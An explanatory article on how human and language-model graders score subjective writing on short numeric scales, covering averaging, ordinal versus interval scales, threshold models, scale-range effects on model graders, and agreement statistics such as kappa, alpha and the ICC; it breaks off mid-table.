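# Measuring subjective quality with Likert-scale grader scores

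## What a grader's score is

A grader's score is a number that a person or language model (the grader) assigns to a piece of writing (the response) to record how good it is. Researchers and companies use these scores for essays, advice, summaries, fiction and other work that has no answer key. Graders usually use a short numbered scale, most often from 1 to 5, which people in the field loosely call a Likert scale after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert. An item is one question that the grader answers on the scale, such as "How clear is this response, from 1 to 5?"

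*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 in which people assessed long machine-written texts. Of these papers, 22% used Likert scales and 21% used other numeric scales, with some using more than one format. Half also used language models as graders.

### From one rating to a published mean

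Suppose a woman's sister wants to borrow money for the third time, and the woman asks a chatbot how to say no without starting a quarrel. The chatbot replies with four paragraphs. Three graders read the reply and rate it from 1 to 5 on each of four items.

| | Clarity | Accuracy | Warmth | Usefulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Grader B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.50 |
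| Grader C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Mean | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.92 |

The twelve ratings average 3.92, which is the response's score. Averaging the rows first or the columns first gives the same result here because every grader answered every item. If some ratings were missing, the two orders could give different results.

A study has graders rate many responses. Among the papers that reported their numbers, Mei and colleagues found medians of three graders and 170 graded samples. If three graders each rate 170 responses on four items, they produce 2,040 ratings, and the paper may publish only the mean, say 3.8, next to the chatbot's name. If x(r, g, i) is the rating that grader g gives response r on item i, the published mean is the sum of every x(r, g, i) divided by R × G × I, for R responses, G graders and I items.

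That division involves many decisions. Adding a 4 to a 5 assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. Warmth counts for a quarter of the total, whether or not anyone considered how much it should matter in a letter about a family quarrel. Grader B found the reply cold and grader C found it warm, and the mean of 3.00 matches only grader A's view.

Graders' scores can also be merged by majority vote or by discussion until the graders agree. About 30% of the papers in the review by Mei and colleagues described a way of resolving disagreements. Of those, 38% used majority vote, 24% used averaging, and 17% used discussion to reach consensus. In the table above, a majority vote would give clarity and accuracy a 4 but would produce no score for warmth or usefulness, where the three graders gave three different numbers. OpenAI's *Grader Models*, a page of the company's developer documentation,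 describes a "multi grader" that combines the outputs of several graders into one score by a stated formula, which lets a developer make warmth count double, for example.

### Likert's scale and the single item

Likert published his method in 1932, in *A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes*. He asked people to respond to a series of statements, each on five steps from "strongly disapprove" through "undecided" to "strongly approve", and then summed their answers. For Likert, each statement with its five answers was an item, and the scale was the sum over a whole set of items, usually eight or more. Most people now picture the five numbered steps when they hear "Likert scale", but in his terms those steps are the answer format of one item.

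To build a scale in Likert's sense, according to *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024), a researcher defines the attribute, writes 80 to 100 candidate items, and picks the best subset through several rounds of pilot tests and statistical analysis. Because the score is a sum over many items, a misread statement or a loaded word adds only a small error to the total, and errors in different directions partly cancel. The pilot data also let the researcher find and drop an item that doesn't correlate with the rest, which isn't possible with a single question.

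Confusing a single item with a Likert scale is an old and common mistake. *Four Years in Review* (2020), a survey of human-robot interaction studies, found that 29% of papers called a single item a Likert scale, and another 14% gave too little detail about their questionnaire to tell whether they had made the same mistake. The mistake doesn't necessarily overturn a paper's conclusion, but it can make a result look more robust than it is.

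Most scores for machine-written text come from single items or short sets of them. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) described the standard protocol in text generation as one rating from 1 to k, where k is usually 5, and noted that researchers seldom justify it. The four items about the letter to the sister are a little better than a single rating, but they still don't form the kind of scale Likert designed. He used many items to measure one attribute, whereas clarity and warmth are different attributes, and a reply can be very clear without being warm at all.

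Another difference is that Likert used people's answers to fixed statements to measure their attitudes. In a study of chatbots, the graders are part of the instrument for measuring the text, so the differences between respondents that Likert was looking for are mostly a nuisance.

### How people and models arrive at a number

A human grader usually starts from written instructions that list the qualities to rate and may include a rubric, the criteria to apply. A fuller rubric has anchor descriptions, which define each point on the scale. For warmth, the anchor for 1 might be "scolds the writer or reads like a form letter", the anchor for 3 "polite, but takes no notice of how the writer feels", and the anchor for 5 "acknowledges the difficulty with the sister and stays kind to both". The grader reads the response, forms an impression, and records the number of the closest description.

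Readers of a published mean often cannot find out what guidelines the graders were given. Nearly all the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed (98%) named the qualities being rated, but only about half gave the guidelines, and only 22% described any procedure for keeping the ratings sound, such as a training round. The graders also vary, and the table does not show whether a 4 for accuracy came from a debt counsellor or a student. Among the papers that gave at least some information about their graders, half included domain experts, 31% included students, and 13% included the paper's own authors.

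A model grader gets the same ingredients in a text prompt. One template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, asks it to rate a response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", and has it write out its reasoning before giving a whole number. The model combines the three qualities into one score, so the weighing that was visible in the table above now happens inside the model.

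A language model writes a score the same way it writes other text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and here it is a digit. When the model reaches the score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, for example 0.2 to "3", 0.5 to "4" and 0.3 to "5". The software then picks a token according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 it takes the most likely token, so the score is 4. At temperature 1 it draws at random according to the probabilities, so it returns a 3 in about one run in five. If the model writes its reasoning first, the tokens drawn for that reasoning also change the probabilities of the digits that follow.

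*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a paper on models that flatter their users, includes a small test of how temperature affects a grader's scores. A model graded 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1.0), for 450 gradings in all. The average standard deviation of the five scores for one response rose from 0.07 to 0.59 to 1.01. The order of the responses was much more stable, and the rank correlation between the mean score and the known level of flattery was about 0.88 at all three temperatures. But the responses came from three levels of flattery that were far apart, and the test ranked them by the mean of five runs. A single grading at temperature 1 is likely to be less reliable for separating two responses of nearly equal quality.

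*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) avoids the draw by using the mean of all the possible scores, each weighted by its probability (s = Σ p(y) · y). In the example this gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1, which reflects the higher probability of 5 than of 3, whereas a score of 4 does not. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a similar average and keeps to a scale of 1 to 5, partly because the method reads the probabilities of a single digit and "10" has two. Widening the scale to seven points brought no improvement (0.254 against 0.263 on a subset of HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions).

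Someone has to choose each part of this set-up, and a mean score obtained under one configuration need not carry over to another. A sample configuration from OpenAI, which has since announced that it is deprecating its grader tools, specifies the instructions, the grading model, the permitted range (0 to 1), a pass mark of 0.5 and the sampling settings. The layout of the rubric can also matter. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a prompt which lists a description for each score turns grading into a multiple-choice question, and they found that models tend to pick options at particular positions in the list. Shuffling the list a few times and averaging the scores reduces the error for most models.

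### Comparing two responses, and ticking criteria

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two responses to the same request, rather than one alone, and says which is better. The grader doesn't have to decide what a 4 means, and people seem to find the task easier. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* cites a 2007 finding that graders took longer and agreed less when they gave Likert ratings than when they ranked outputs.

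However, a comparison doesn't measure how good either response is. Both replies to the woman with the sister may be bad, and one of them will still win. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of responses. Four responses to one request form six pairs, and 170 would form 14,365. The order of the responses may also affect the grader's choice.

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured that last effect while testing five scoring formats on the same 15,406 responses with three model graders. As a check, each model also compared a response with an identical copy, where the only sensible verdict is a tie. The DeepSeek and Qwen models called a tie 96% and nearly 100% of the time, respectively. Nemotron did so only 42% of the time, and its verdicts leaned heavily towards whichever copy came first. Running each pair in both orders exposes this bias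 and lets the researcher cancel it.

The grader can also answer yes or no, most simply by accepting or rejecting the whole response. Gondara and colleagues included this format among those they tested, and it proved very coarse. Each request had about four candidate responses, and two or more of them tied for the top score in 77–78% of requests, compared with 60–66% for a 1–5 rating and 40–47% for a score from 0 to 100. The 0–100 scale was less fine than it looks, because the models used only 33 to 37 of its 101 values and most of their scores were multiples of five. All these figures come from runs that always took the most likely token. Weighting the scores by probability, as described above, would break many of the ties.

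A checklist uses yes and no differently. The grader marks whether the reply meets each of several narrow criteria, such as whether it offers a sentence that the woman could actually say, mentions that this is the third request, and avoids insulting the sister. Ten criteria give eleven possible totals. Adding up many items is in one respect closer to what Likert had in mind than a single rating from 1 to 5. RAND, the American research institute, tested five methods for model graders, including a single rubric, a list of items and a decomposition into criteria.

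Graders can still disagree on narrow questions. Mei and colleagues coded their own sample of papers using yes/no questions as plain as whether a paper states the number of graders. After weeks of training, the coders matched the lead authors' answers only 81% of the time.

*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that attempts to make model graders more reliable have concentrated on prompts, criteria, calibration and training, and that researchers have rarely run experiments that vary the numerical scale.

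### What makes a domain subjective

For grading purposes, a domain is subjective when its questions have no answer that anyone can look up, quality has several aspects that can conflict, and competent people disagree for reasons they can defend. Arithmetic is not subjective, since a grader who marks 7 × 8 = 54 as correct has made a mistake. The letter about the sister meets all three conditions. It has no answer to look up, and making the refusal softer may also make it less clear. A family therapist may prefer a reply that keeps the sisters on speaking terms, while a debt counsellor may prefer one that makes the refusal final.

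Subjectivity is a matter of degree. A grader can check a reply's claim about the law on loans within a family, so the accuracy item may be much less subjective than the warmth item. What counts as quality also depends on the task. Mei and colleagues found that studies of story generation very often rated coherence and studies of question answering most often rated correctness, though there was wide variation even between studies of the same task. They also warn that low agreement between graders can come from a mix of real subjectivity and badly written instructions.

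Another difficulty with a short scale is that a whole-number rating can be indeterminate when quality is ambiguous, as *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes from earlier work. A grader who thinks 3 and 4 both fairly describe a reply's warmth still has to choose one, and may choose the other the next day without having changed her mind.

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, evaluates scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses rather than from error. A bathroom scale is reliable if its readings differ between people of different weights but hardly change when the same person steps off and on again. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended quality. A reliable scale can be a valid measure of weight but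 a poor measure of fitness.

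## Whether the steps of the scale are equal

Taking the mean of graders' scores treats the steps of the scale as equal, which they may not be. On the warmth item for the letter about the sister, a reply with a 3 is warmer than a reply with a 1, but nobody knows whether a reply with a 5 is warmer than the 3 by the same amount. Averaging several people's weights makes sense because the kilogram between 60 and 61 is the same size as the one between 90 and 91.

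### Order and distance

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) responded to a British committee that had argued for seven years over whether anyone could measure human sensation. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

An ordinal scale shows only which of two things has more of some quality. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the quality measured. The only changes allowed on an interval scale have the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Stevens judged a statistic by whether it remains valid under the changes that the scale permits. By that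 test, medians and percentiles can be used on an ordinal scale, but means and standard deviations need an interval scale. Even an interval scale has no true zero, so a reply with a 4 isn't twice as good as a reply with a 2, and a chatbot that goes from 3.8 to 4.0 hasn't become 5% better.

The argument against averaging ratings runs as follows:

1. A rating tells us that the grader put one response above, below or level with another, and nothing about how far apart they are.
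2. If only the order carries information, any relabelling of the points that keeps their order records the grader's judgement equally well.
3. Some of these relabellings change which of two responses has the higher mean.
4. A result that depends on an arbitrary choice of labels is not a result about the responses.

So nobody should rank responses by their mean ratings. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) gives the example of a mathematics test that measures only order. Squaring the scores keeps the children in the same order, but boys may significantly outperform girls on the original scores and not on the squared ones.

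Relabeling the points of a scale can reverse which of two responses has the higher mean, even with only six ratings. If three graders give response A 3, 3 and 3, and give response B 2, 2 and 4, A's mean is 3 and B's is about 2.67. If the five points are relabeled as 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, A's mean is still 3, but B's rises to about 3.33.

| | Original ratings | Mean | Relabelled ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
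| Response A | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| Response B | 2, 2, 4 | 2.67 | 2, 2, 6 | 3.33 |

B now leads, although no grader has changed her mind. A has the higher median both times (3 against 2), but using the median means ignoring the grader who liked B best.

A mean rating equals the lowest label plus, for each step up the scale, the size of the step times the share of ratings at or above the top of that step. Relabelling changes the step sizes but not the shares. All of A's ratings reach 3, compared with a third of B's, but a third of B's reach 4 and none of A's do, so B comes out ahead if the step from 3 to 4 is large enough. No relabelling can reverse the order of two responses if one has at least as large a share of ratings as the other at or above every point. For example, a response rated 4, 4 and 5 has a higher mean than one rated 2, 3 and 4 whatever the labels. Anyone with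 the individual ratings can check for this, but a published mean isn't enough.

Stevens gave averages of ordinal data "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal.

### The case for averaging anyway

The most famous reply is a humorous story. *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) describes a professor who forbids his students to average test scores but secretly does it himself. In retirement he sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician finds that the freshmen's 1,600 numbers average 50.3, while all the numbers put into the machine average 54.3 with a standard deviation of 16. The gap is ten standard errors (4 ÷ 16 × √1,600), far too large for chance. The professor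 objects that the numbers only tell players apart and cannot be added. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

If a mean can be informative even for shirt numbers, it seems pedantic to forbid it for ratings. Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that the parable rests on a hidden premise that the numbers measure only the players' identities. The statistician's conclusion is about the machine, and in their view the average number it issues measures its bias on an interval scale, so the test satisfies Stevens's rule. I think the same distinction applies to grading.

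A statistical test can show that graders gave two chatbots different ratings more often than chance would explain. But the size of the scale's steps matters when we infer from a higher mean rating that one chatbot writes better replies.

Other defenders accept the logic but say it rarely matters in practice. In simulations going back to the 1930s, statisticians have found that the usual tests on means give nearly the right answers on data that break the tests' assumptions. Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, rely on such simulations of the F-test, which compares the means of several groups. The one exception they mention is that the test can go wrong when the groups' variances differ, though they think the difference has to be extreme. These simulations establish that a test gives correct results about the means of the numbers,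 but not that those means follow the quality behind the numbers.

In their reply to Jamieson (2004), who held that Likert data are ordinal, Carifio and Perla also argue from what Likert meant by a scale. They say that a sum over at least eight related items behaves like interval data even if each item alone does not, and they compare items to atoms and scales to molecules, which have properties that no single atom has. This argument gives little support for treating most grades of machine-written text as interval data, because such grading rarely uses these sums. Carifio and Perla say that researchers should analyse a single item only very rarely. Jamieson also points out that even if the steps are equal, researchers still have to deal with ratings that pile up on one side, as when most students "agree" or "strongly agree" that a course was useful, or that split into two groups.

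Some statisticians reject Stevens's categories altogether. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that real data don't always fall neatly into one of his types. Ratings from 1 to 5 are a plausible example, since a grader who gives three responses a 1, a 2 and a 5 probably means more than their order. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) concludes that researchers may do better to examine the assumptions behind an analysis than to follow Stevens's list of permitted statistics. For ratings, examining the assumptions means writing down how graders turn their judgements into numbers.

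### A continuous judgement cut into categories

In the threshold model, which statisticians call ordered probit, each grader's judgement of a response is a point on a continuous line. These judgements follow a bell curve across graders, with mean μ (the latent mean, so called because nobody observes it) and standard deviation σ (the spread). Four cuts divide the line into five stretches, numbered 1 to 5, and the grader reports the number of the stretch where her judgement falls. The probability of a rating of k or higher is Φ((μ − c)/σ), where c is the cut at the lower end of stretch k and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

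Suppose the cuts between scores are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so that the inner steps are equal, and graders score two replies to the woman with the sister. One reply is sensible and plain, and graders broadly agree about it. The other contains a joke about the sister's finances that some graders love and others find cruel. Both replies have a latent mean of 4, but the spread is 1 for the plain reply and 2 for the one with the joke.

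| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply (spread 1) | 0.6% | 6.1% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 30.9% | 3.93 |
| Joking reply (spread 2) | 10.6% | 12.1% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 40.1% | 3.67 |

The joking reply gets more 5s but has the lower mean, because a grader who loves it can't score it above 5, while a grader who dislikes it can score it much lower. Near the bottom of the scale, a larger spread raises the observed mean instead. With a latent mean of 2, the observed means would be 2.07 for the smaller spread and 2.33 for the larger. At a latent mean of 3, the middle of the scale, the spread doesn't change the observed mean.

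A larger study only makes the researcher more confident of a difference that doesn't exist in the latent means. The expected gap of 0.26 is about two standard errors with 170 independent ratings of each reply, and more than six with 1,700.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, used this model to argue against plain means. They looked at articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned the word "Likert", and every article that analysed ordinal data treated the steps between numbers as equal. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to the alternative methods, gives the number of articles as 68.

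Liddell and Kruschke then demonstrated three kinds of error. A false alarm is a difference in observed means when the latent means are equal, as with the two replies above. A miss is equal observed means when the latent means differ. If the joking reply had a latent mean of about 4.43, it would be better than the plain reply, but both would score 3.93. An inversion is a difference in observed means that reverses the order of the latent means. If the joking reply had a latent mean of 4.2, it would be slightly better than the plain reply but would score 3.79 against the plain reply's 3.93.

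They found the same errors in regression trends and in interactions, such as whether a new prompt improves one chatbot more than another. Their real data included film ratings from one to five stars. For one pair of films, the two methods gave strongly opposite results, and the threshold model fitted the ratings much better. Such ratings can be very polarised. Of 1,201 ratings for the film *Miss Sloane*, 793 were five stars, 180 were one star and only 48 were three.

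Liddell and Kruschke also report that averaging over several ordinal items doesn't reduce the problem, which contradicts Carifio and Perla. A likely reason follows from the threshold model. If eight items each turn a latent mean of 4 into 3.67 for the joking reply and 3.93 for the plain one, the eight-item averages will also be 3.67 and 3.93. Averaging cancels errors that go in different directions, but these all go in the same direction. Liddell and Kruschke seem to have the better argument here, at least when some responses divide graders more than others.

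The threshold model estimates the cuts from the data, so it doesn't assume equal steps, but it does assume a bell curve. A curve of another shape could produce exactly the same ratings if the latent line were stretched and the cuts moved to match. The model can fit almost any set of five percentages for a single response, so researchers can test it only when several responses share the same cuts. It also needs many ratings. Three graders are too few to show the spread of opinion about one response, so in practice a researcher would estimate a spread for each chatbot from all its responses together. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting these models in the statistical language R.

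The plain mean is good enough for many everyday comparisons. If two responses have the same latent spread and the same thresholds between ratings, the one with the higher latent mean also has the higher expected rating, even if the steps are unequal. Unequal steps also can't reverse the order when one response has at least as large a share of ratings at or above every point of the scale. The plain mean is most likely to mislead when responses near the top or bottom differ in how divisive they are, which is common in fiction, humour and personal advice. It also measures the size of an improvement poorly, because a gain from 2.5 to 3.0 may not equal a gain from 4.0 to 4.5. Publishing the percentage of ratings at each point takes almost no effort and lets readers check whether the order depends on the numbers assigned to the points.

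### The same response on thirteen ranges

With a model grader, a researcher can change the numbers on the scale and hold everything else fixed. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with thirteen ranges, including 0 to 5, 0 to 1,000, −5 to 5 and the deliberately odd 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, both wrote and graded the responses. The prompt asked for one number within the range and didn't describe any of the points. Kim and colleagues then converted every score to a 0 to 100 scale by subtracting the minimum, dividing by the width of the range and multiplying by 100.

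Changing the scoring range transforms scores by a formula of the form ax + b, which preserves an interval scale. If the grader measured quality on an interval scale, scores from different ranges would therefore match after conversion to a common range, apart from rounding. But the converted scores differed from the result on the 0–5 range by more than 10 points in 14.2% of cases and by more than 20 in 5.7%. The range from 0.74 to 1.48 differed most, with a gap of more than 10 points in 24.0% of cases. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, using this range lowered the average score from 89.9 to 79.9.

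Some of this movement may be ordinary variation between runs. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but they do not report having the model grade the same responses twice on the same range.

They also found movement above 10 points more often on tasks that call for judgement (19.9% of cases) than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%). Much of this gap comes from placing IFEval, a test of whether a response follows explicit instructions, in the judgement group. IFEval had the highest rate, 26.0%, and moving it to the checkable group would change the averages to 17.9% for judgement tasks and 14.6% for checkable ones. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests also in the judgement group, had a rate of only 9.9%, perhaps because nearly all its scores were close to the maximum.

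The model seems to favour familiar numbers without working out how far up the range they lie. Kim and colleagues compared its scores on several narrow ranges with its scores on a 0–100 scale. When the range had a round maximum, such as 3 to 4, the score moved by more than 10 points in 14% to 16% of cases. This rose to 59.2% for the range from 3.7 to 4.7 and 81.5% for the range from 6.2 to 7.2. On that last range, the model gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of its gradings. A 7.0 looks almost perfect when the top score is 7.2, but it converts to only 80 out of 100. The range from 1.3 to 2.04 had little effect on scores, because a 2.0 there converts to about 95.

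Kim and colleagues tried two remedies in the prompt. One listed every permitted score, and the other told the model to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of cases on the 6.2–7.2 range that were more than 10 points away from the 0–5 result.

| | Original prompt | List of permitted scores | Meaning of top and bottom stated |
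|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 64.8 | 25.4 | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7 | 81.1 | 28.6 |
| IFEval | 92.9 | 83.4 | 54.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1 | 93.7 | 71.6 |

Defining the ends of the range nearly solved the problem for mathematics, but most of it remained for Arena-Hard. One possible explanation is that the model can recognise a fully correct proof but has no comparable standard for a perfect answer to an open request. Few people would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, so these figures are best read as a stress test.

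The choice of grader also matters. Kim and colleagues compared seventeen models on the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges, using science and mathematics questions. The share of cases that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger models were usually, but not always, steadier.

The ranking of whole systems was much more stable than the scores. When GPT-5-mini graded eight response-writing models on six of the ranges, their ranking never changed on either MATH-500 or Arena-Hard, but the distances between them depended on the range printed in the prompt. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini led Gemma-3-12B by 2.0 points on the 0–5 range, by 1.3 on the range from 0.74 to 1.48, and by 4.4 on a range from −2.35 to 7.85.

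## How agreement between graders is measured

Two graders can rank responses in the same order while giving them different scores. Agreement is how closely graders' scores for the same response match. Consistency is how closely their rankings match, whatever scores they use. Suppose graders A and B read four replies to the same message. A scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, and B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The graders are perfectly consistent because they rank the replies in the same order, but they never agree exactly because B scores each one a point lower.

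Researchers can measure agreement between graders with many different coefficients. For these eight scores, the common ones range from −0.23 to 1, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows which coefficient was used.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the percentage of responses to which both graders gave the same score. It is easy to understand, but it counts a 4 and a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Some researchers count scores within one point as a match, which would raise agreement from 0% to 100% for two graders who always differ by one point.

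Percent agreement also includes matches that happen by chance. If two graders each give 5s to a random 80% of replies and 4s to the rest, they will still match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of replies on average.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each grader gave each score as often as she actually did, but in random order. To get p_e, we multiply the two graders' shares for each score and add up the products. Kappa is 1 when the graders always match and 0 when they match as often as chance predicts. A and B each used four different scores once and had three of those scores in common, so p_e is 3 × 1/16, or 0.19, and kappa is −0.23.

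That result is strange, because the two graders see the same differences between the replies. It arises because kappa ignores the order of the scores, so it counts a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Kappa suits yes/no criteria and unordered categories, but it is a poor choice for a scale from 1 to 5.

### Ninety per cent agreement and a kappa below zero

A more disputed property of kappa is that it can be low even when graders agree on most items, if they give nearly all of them the same score. Suppose two graders score 100 replies from a good chatbot, and both give the top score of 5 to the same 90. On five of the others, the first grader gives a 5 and the second a 4, and on the last five the scores are reversed. The graders agree on 90% of the replies. But each gave a 5 to 95 replies, so chance alone would produce 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement, and kappa is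 about −0.05.

Now suppose the same graders score a more mixed set of replies. They both give the top score to 45, both give a lower score to another 45, and disagree on the other ten, as before. Agreement is still 90%, but kappa is now 0.80.

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) called it a paradox that graders can agree often and still have a low kappa, and many researchers have since treated this as a defect. Suppose two graders each misjudge whether a reply deserves the top score 5% of the time, independently of each other and of the reply. They will agree on 90.5% of any set. If half the replies deserve the top score, kappa is 0.81. If 95% deserve it, kappa drops to 0.45, and if all of them do, it is 0. The graders are equally careful each time, so we can't tell from a low kappa whether the graders were careless or the replies were nearly all good.

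Vach defended kappa in *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter* (2005). An example in *Reliability and Measurement Error*, a textbook chapter by Newman and Kohn, illustrates the case for kappa. Two radiologists read 200 X-rays, and each calls five abnormal, with no overlap. They agree on 95% of the films but on none that either called abnormal, so the 95% is no evidence that they can reliably identify abnormal X-rays.

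The defenders seem to be right about what the scores are worth. In the chatbot example, ten replies were marked down, each by only one of the two graders, so the scores don't help identify the weaker replies. But the critics are right that this result depends on the replies as well as the graders. It would be a mistake to dismiss the graders, who might do very well on a more varied set.

Estimating chance agreement in other ways doesn't resolve the problem. Gwet (2008) proposed a coefficient designed for cases of high agreement. On the same 100 replies, it is 0.89, a high value even though the two graders never agreed that a reply fell short.

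In a companion paper, Feinstein and Cicchetti proposed addressing this by reporting agreement separately for each category. The two graders' top scores were matched by a top score from the other grader 95% of the time, while none of their lower scores were matched by a lower score. These two figures show the problem better than any single coefficient. A teaching page called *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends choosing a balanced sample when planning a reliability study. This is a good way to find out what graders can do, but the result won't describe how well they separate the replies of a chatbot that is nearly always good.

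### Counting near misses

Weighted kappa gives a penalty to each disagreement according to its size:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The result depends on which penalty the researcher chooses. A and B get 0.33 if the penalty equals the distance between the two scores, and 0.71 if it equals the squared distance. The second figure is higher because chance would produce some large gaps, and squaring makes those count for much more. Both versions assume equal steps along the scale, so the doubts about averaging apply here too.

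In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*, Cicchetti and Fleiss concluded from simulations that weighted kappa is the right statistic when two graders give ordered scores. They found that its significance test needs 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale, not the 200 estimated earlier.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, has a similar form:

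α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For scores on an interval scale, D_o is the average squared difference between two scores for the same response, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole data set. For A and B, D_o is 1 and D_e is 3.43, which makes alpha 0.71. Other versions of alpha define the difference for ranks or unordered categories. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing scores, so it suits studies where each grader scores only some of the responses.

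Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each grader gives each score, while alpha pools all the graders' scores first. Consider two pairs of graders who each score 100 replies as good or bad and agree on 60. In the first pair, both graders call 50 replies good. In the second, one calls 70 good and the other only 30. Alpha is 0.20 for both pairs, but kappa is 0.20 for the first and 0.31 for the second, so the pair with such different standards gets the higher kappa. This is the other paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described. It is a good reason to prefer alpha when the graders are supposed to be interchangeable.

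### Correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

In this formula, a and b are the two graders' scores for a response, and ā and b̄ are their average scores. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only whether the graders put the responses in the same order. Both correlations are 1 for A and B.

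Pearson's and Spearman's correlations between two graders' scores stay the same if one grader adds a point to every score. Pearson's also stays the same if she doubles every score, and Spearman's if she changes the scores in any way that keeps their order. Spearman's is therefore a sensible choice when the scores will be used only to rank responses. But when graders score a hundred responses on a five-point scale, many responses will be tied, and a high correlation may come mostly from the graders agreeing on which responses are very bad and which are very good.

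The CBU statistics Wiki, from a Cambridge research unit, warns against using correlation to measure agreement. If one grader always gives half the other's score, the correlation is 1 even though their scores are far apart.

*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) points to the concordance correlation coefficient as a better measure for readings on a continuous scale. The coefficient measures how far the pairs of scores lie from the line on which both scores are equal. Its value for A and B is 0.71.

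### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) most closely matches the definition of reliability as a share of variance. Its basic formula divides the variance between responses by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. Versions of the ICC differ in which sources of variance count as unwanted.

The calculation starts from a table with n responses and k graders. It needs three quantities, which statisticians call mean squares:

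- MS_R is k times the variance of the responses' average scores.
- MS_G is n times the variance of the graders' average scores.
- MS_E measures what is left after allowing for both kinds of average.

The two main versions for a single grader are

consistency ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / [MS_R + (k − 1)MS_E]

absolute-agreement ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / [MS_R + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_G − MS_E)]

For A and B, MS_R is 3.33 and MS_G is 2. MS_E is 0 because the one-point gap accounts for every difference between their scores. The consistency ICC is 3.33 / 3.33 = 1. The absolute ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + ½ × 2) = 0.77, which is lower because its denominator includes an extra term for the gap between the graders' averages.

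Consistency has a narrower meaning here than in a correlation. Koo and Li (2016) explain in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* that it concerns whether one grader's score equals the other's plus a constant. A grader whose scores are always half the other's does not meet this definition. If one grader gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and the other gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, the consistency ICC is 0.80 and the absolute ICC is 0.48.

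An ICC also depends on how much the responses differ. If A had given 4, 4, 5 and 5 and B had given 3, 3, 4 and 4, the gap would still be one point every time, but the absolute ICC would be only 0.40 because that gap is now large compared with the differences between responses.

The table gives the main coefficients for both worked examples.

| | A and B, always one point apart | 100 replies, 90 shared top scores |
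|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | −0.05 |
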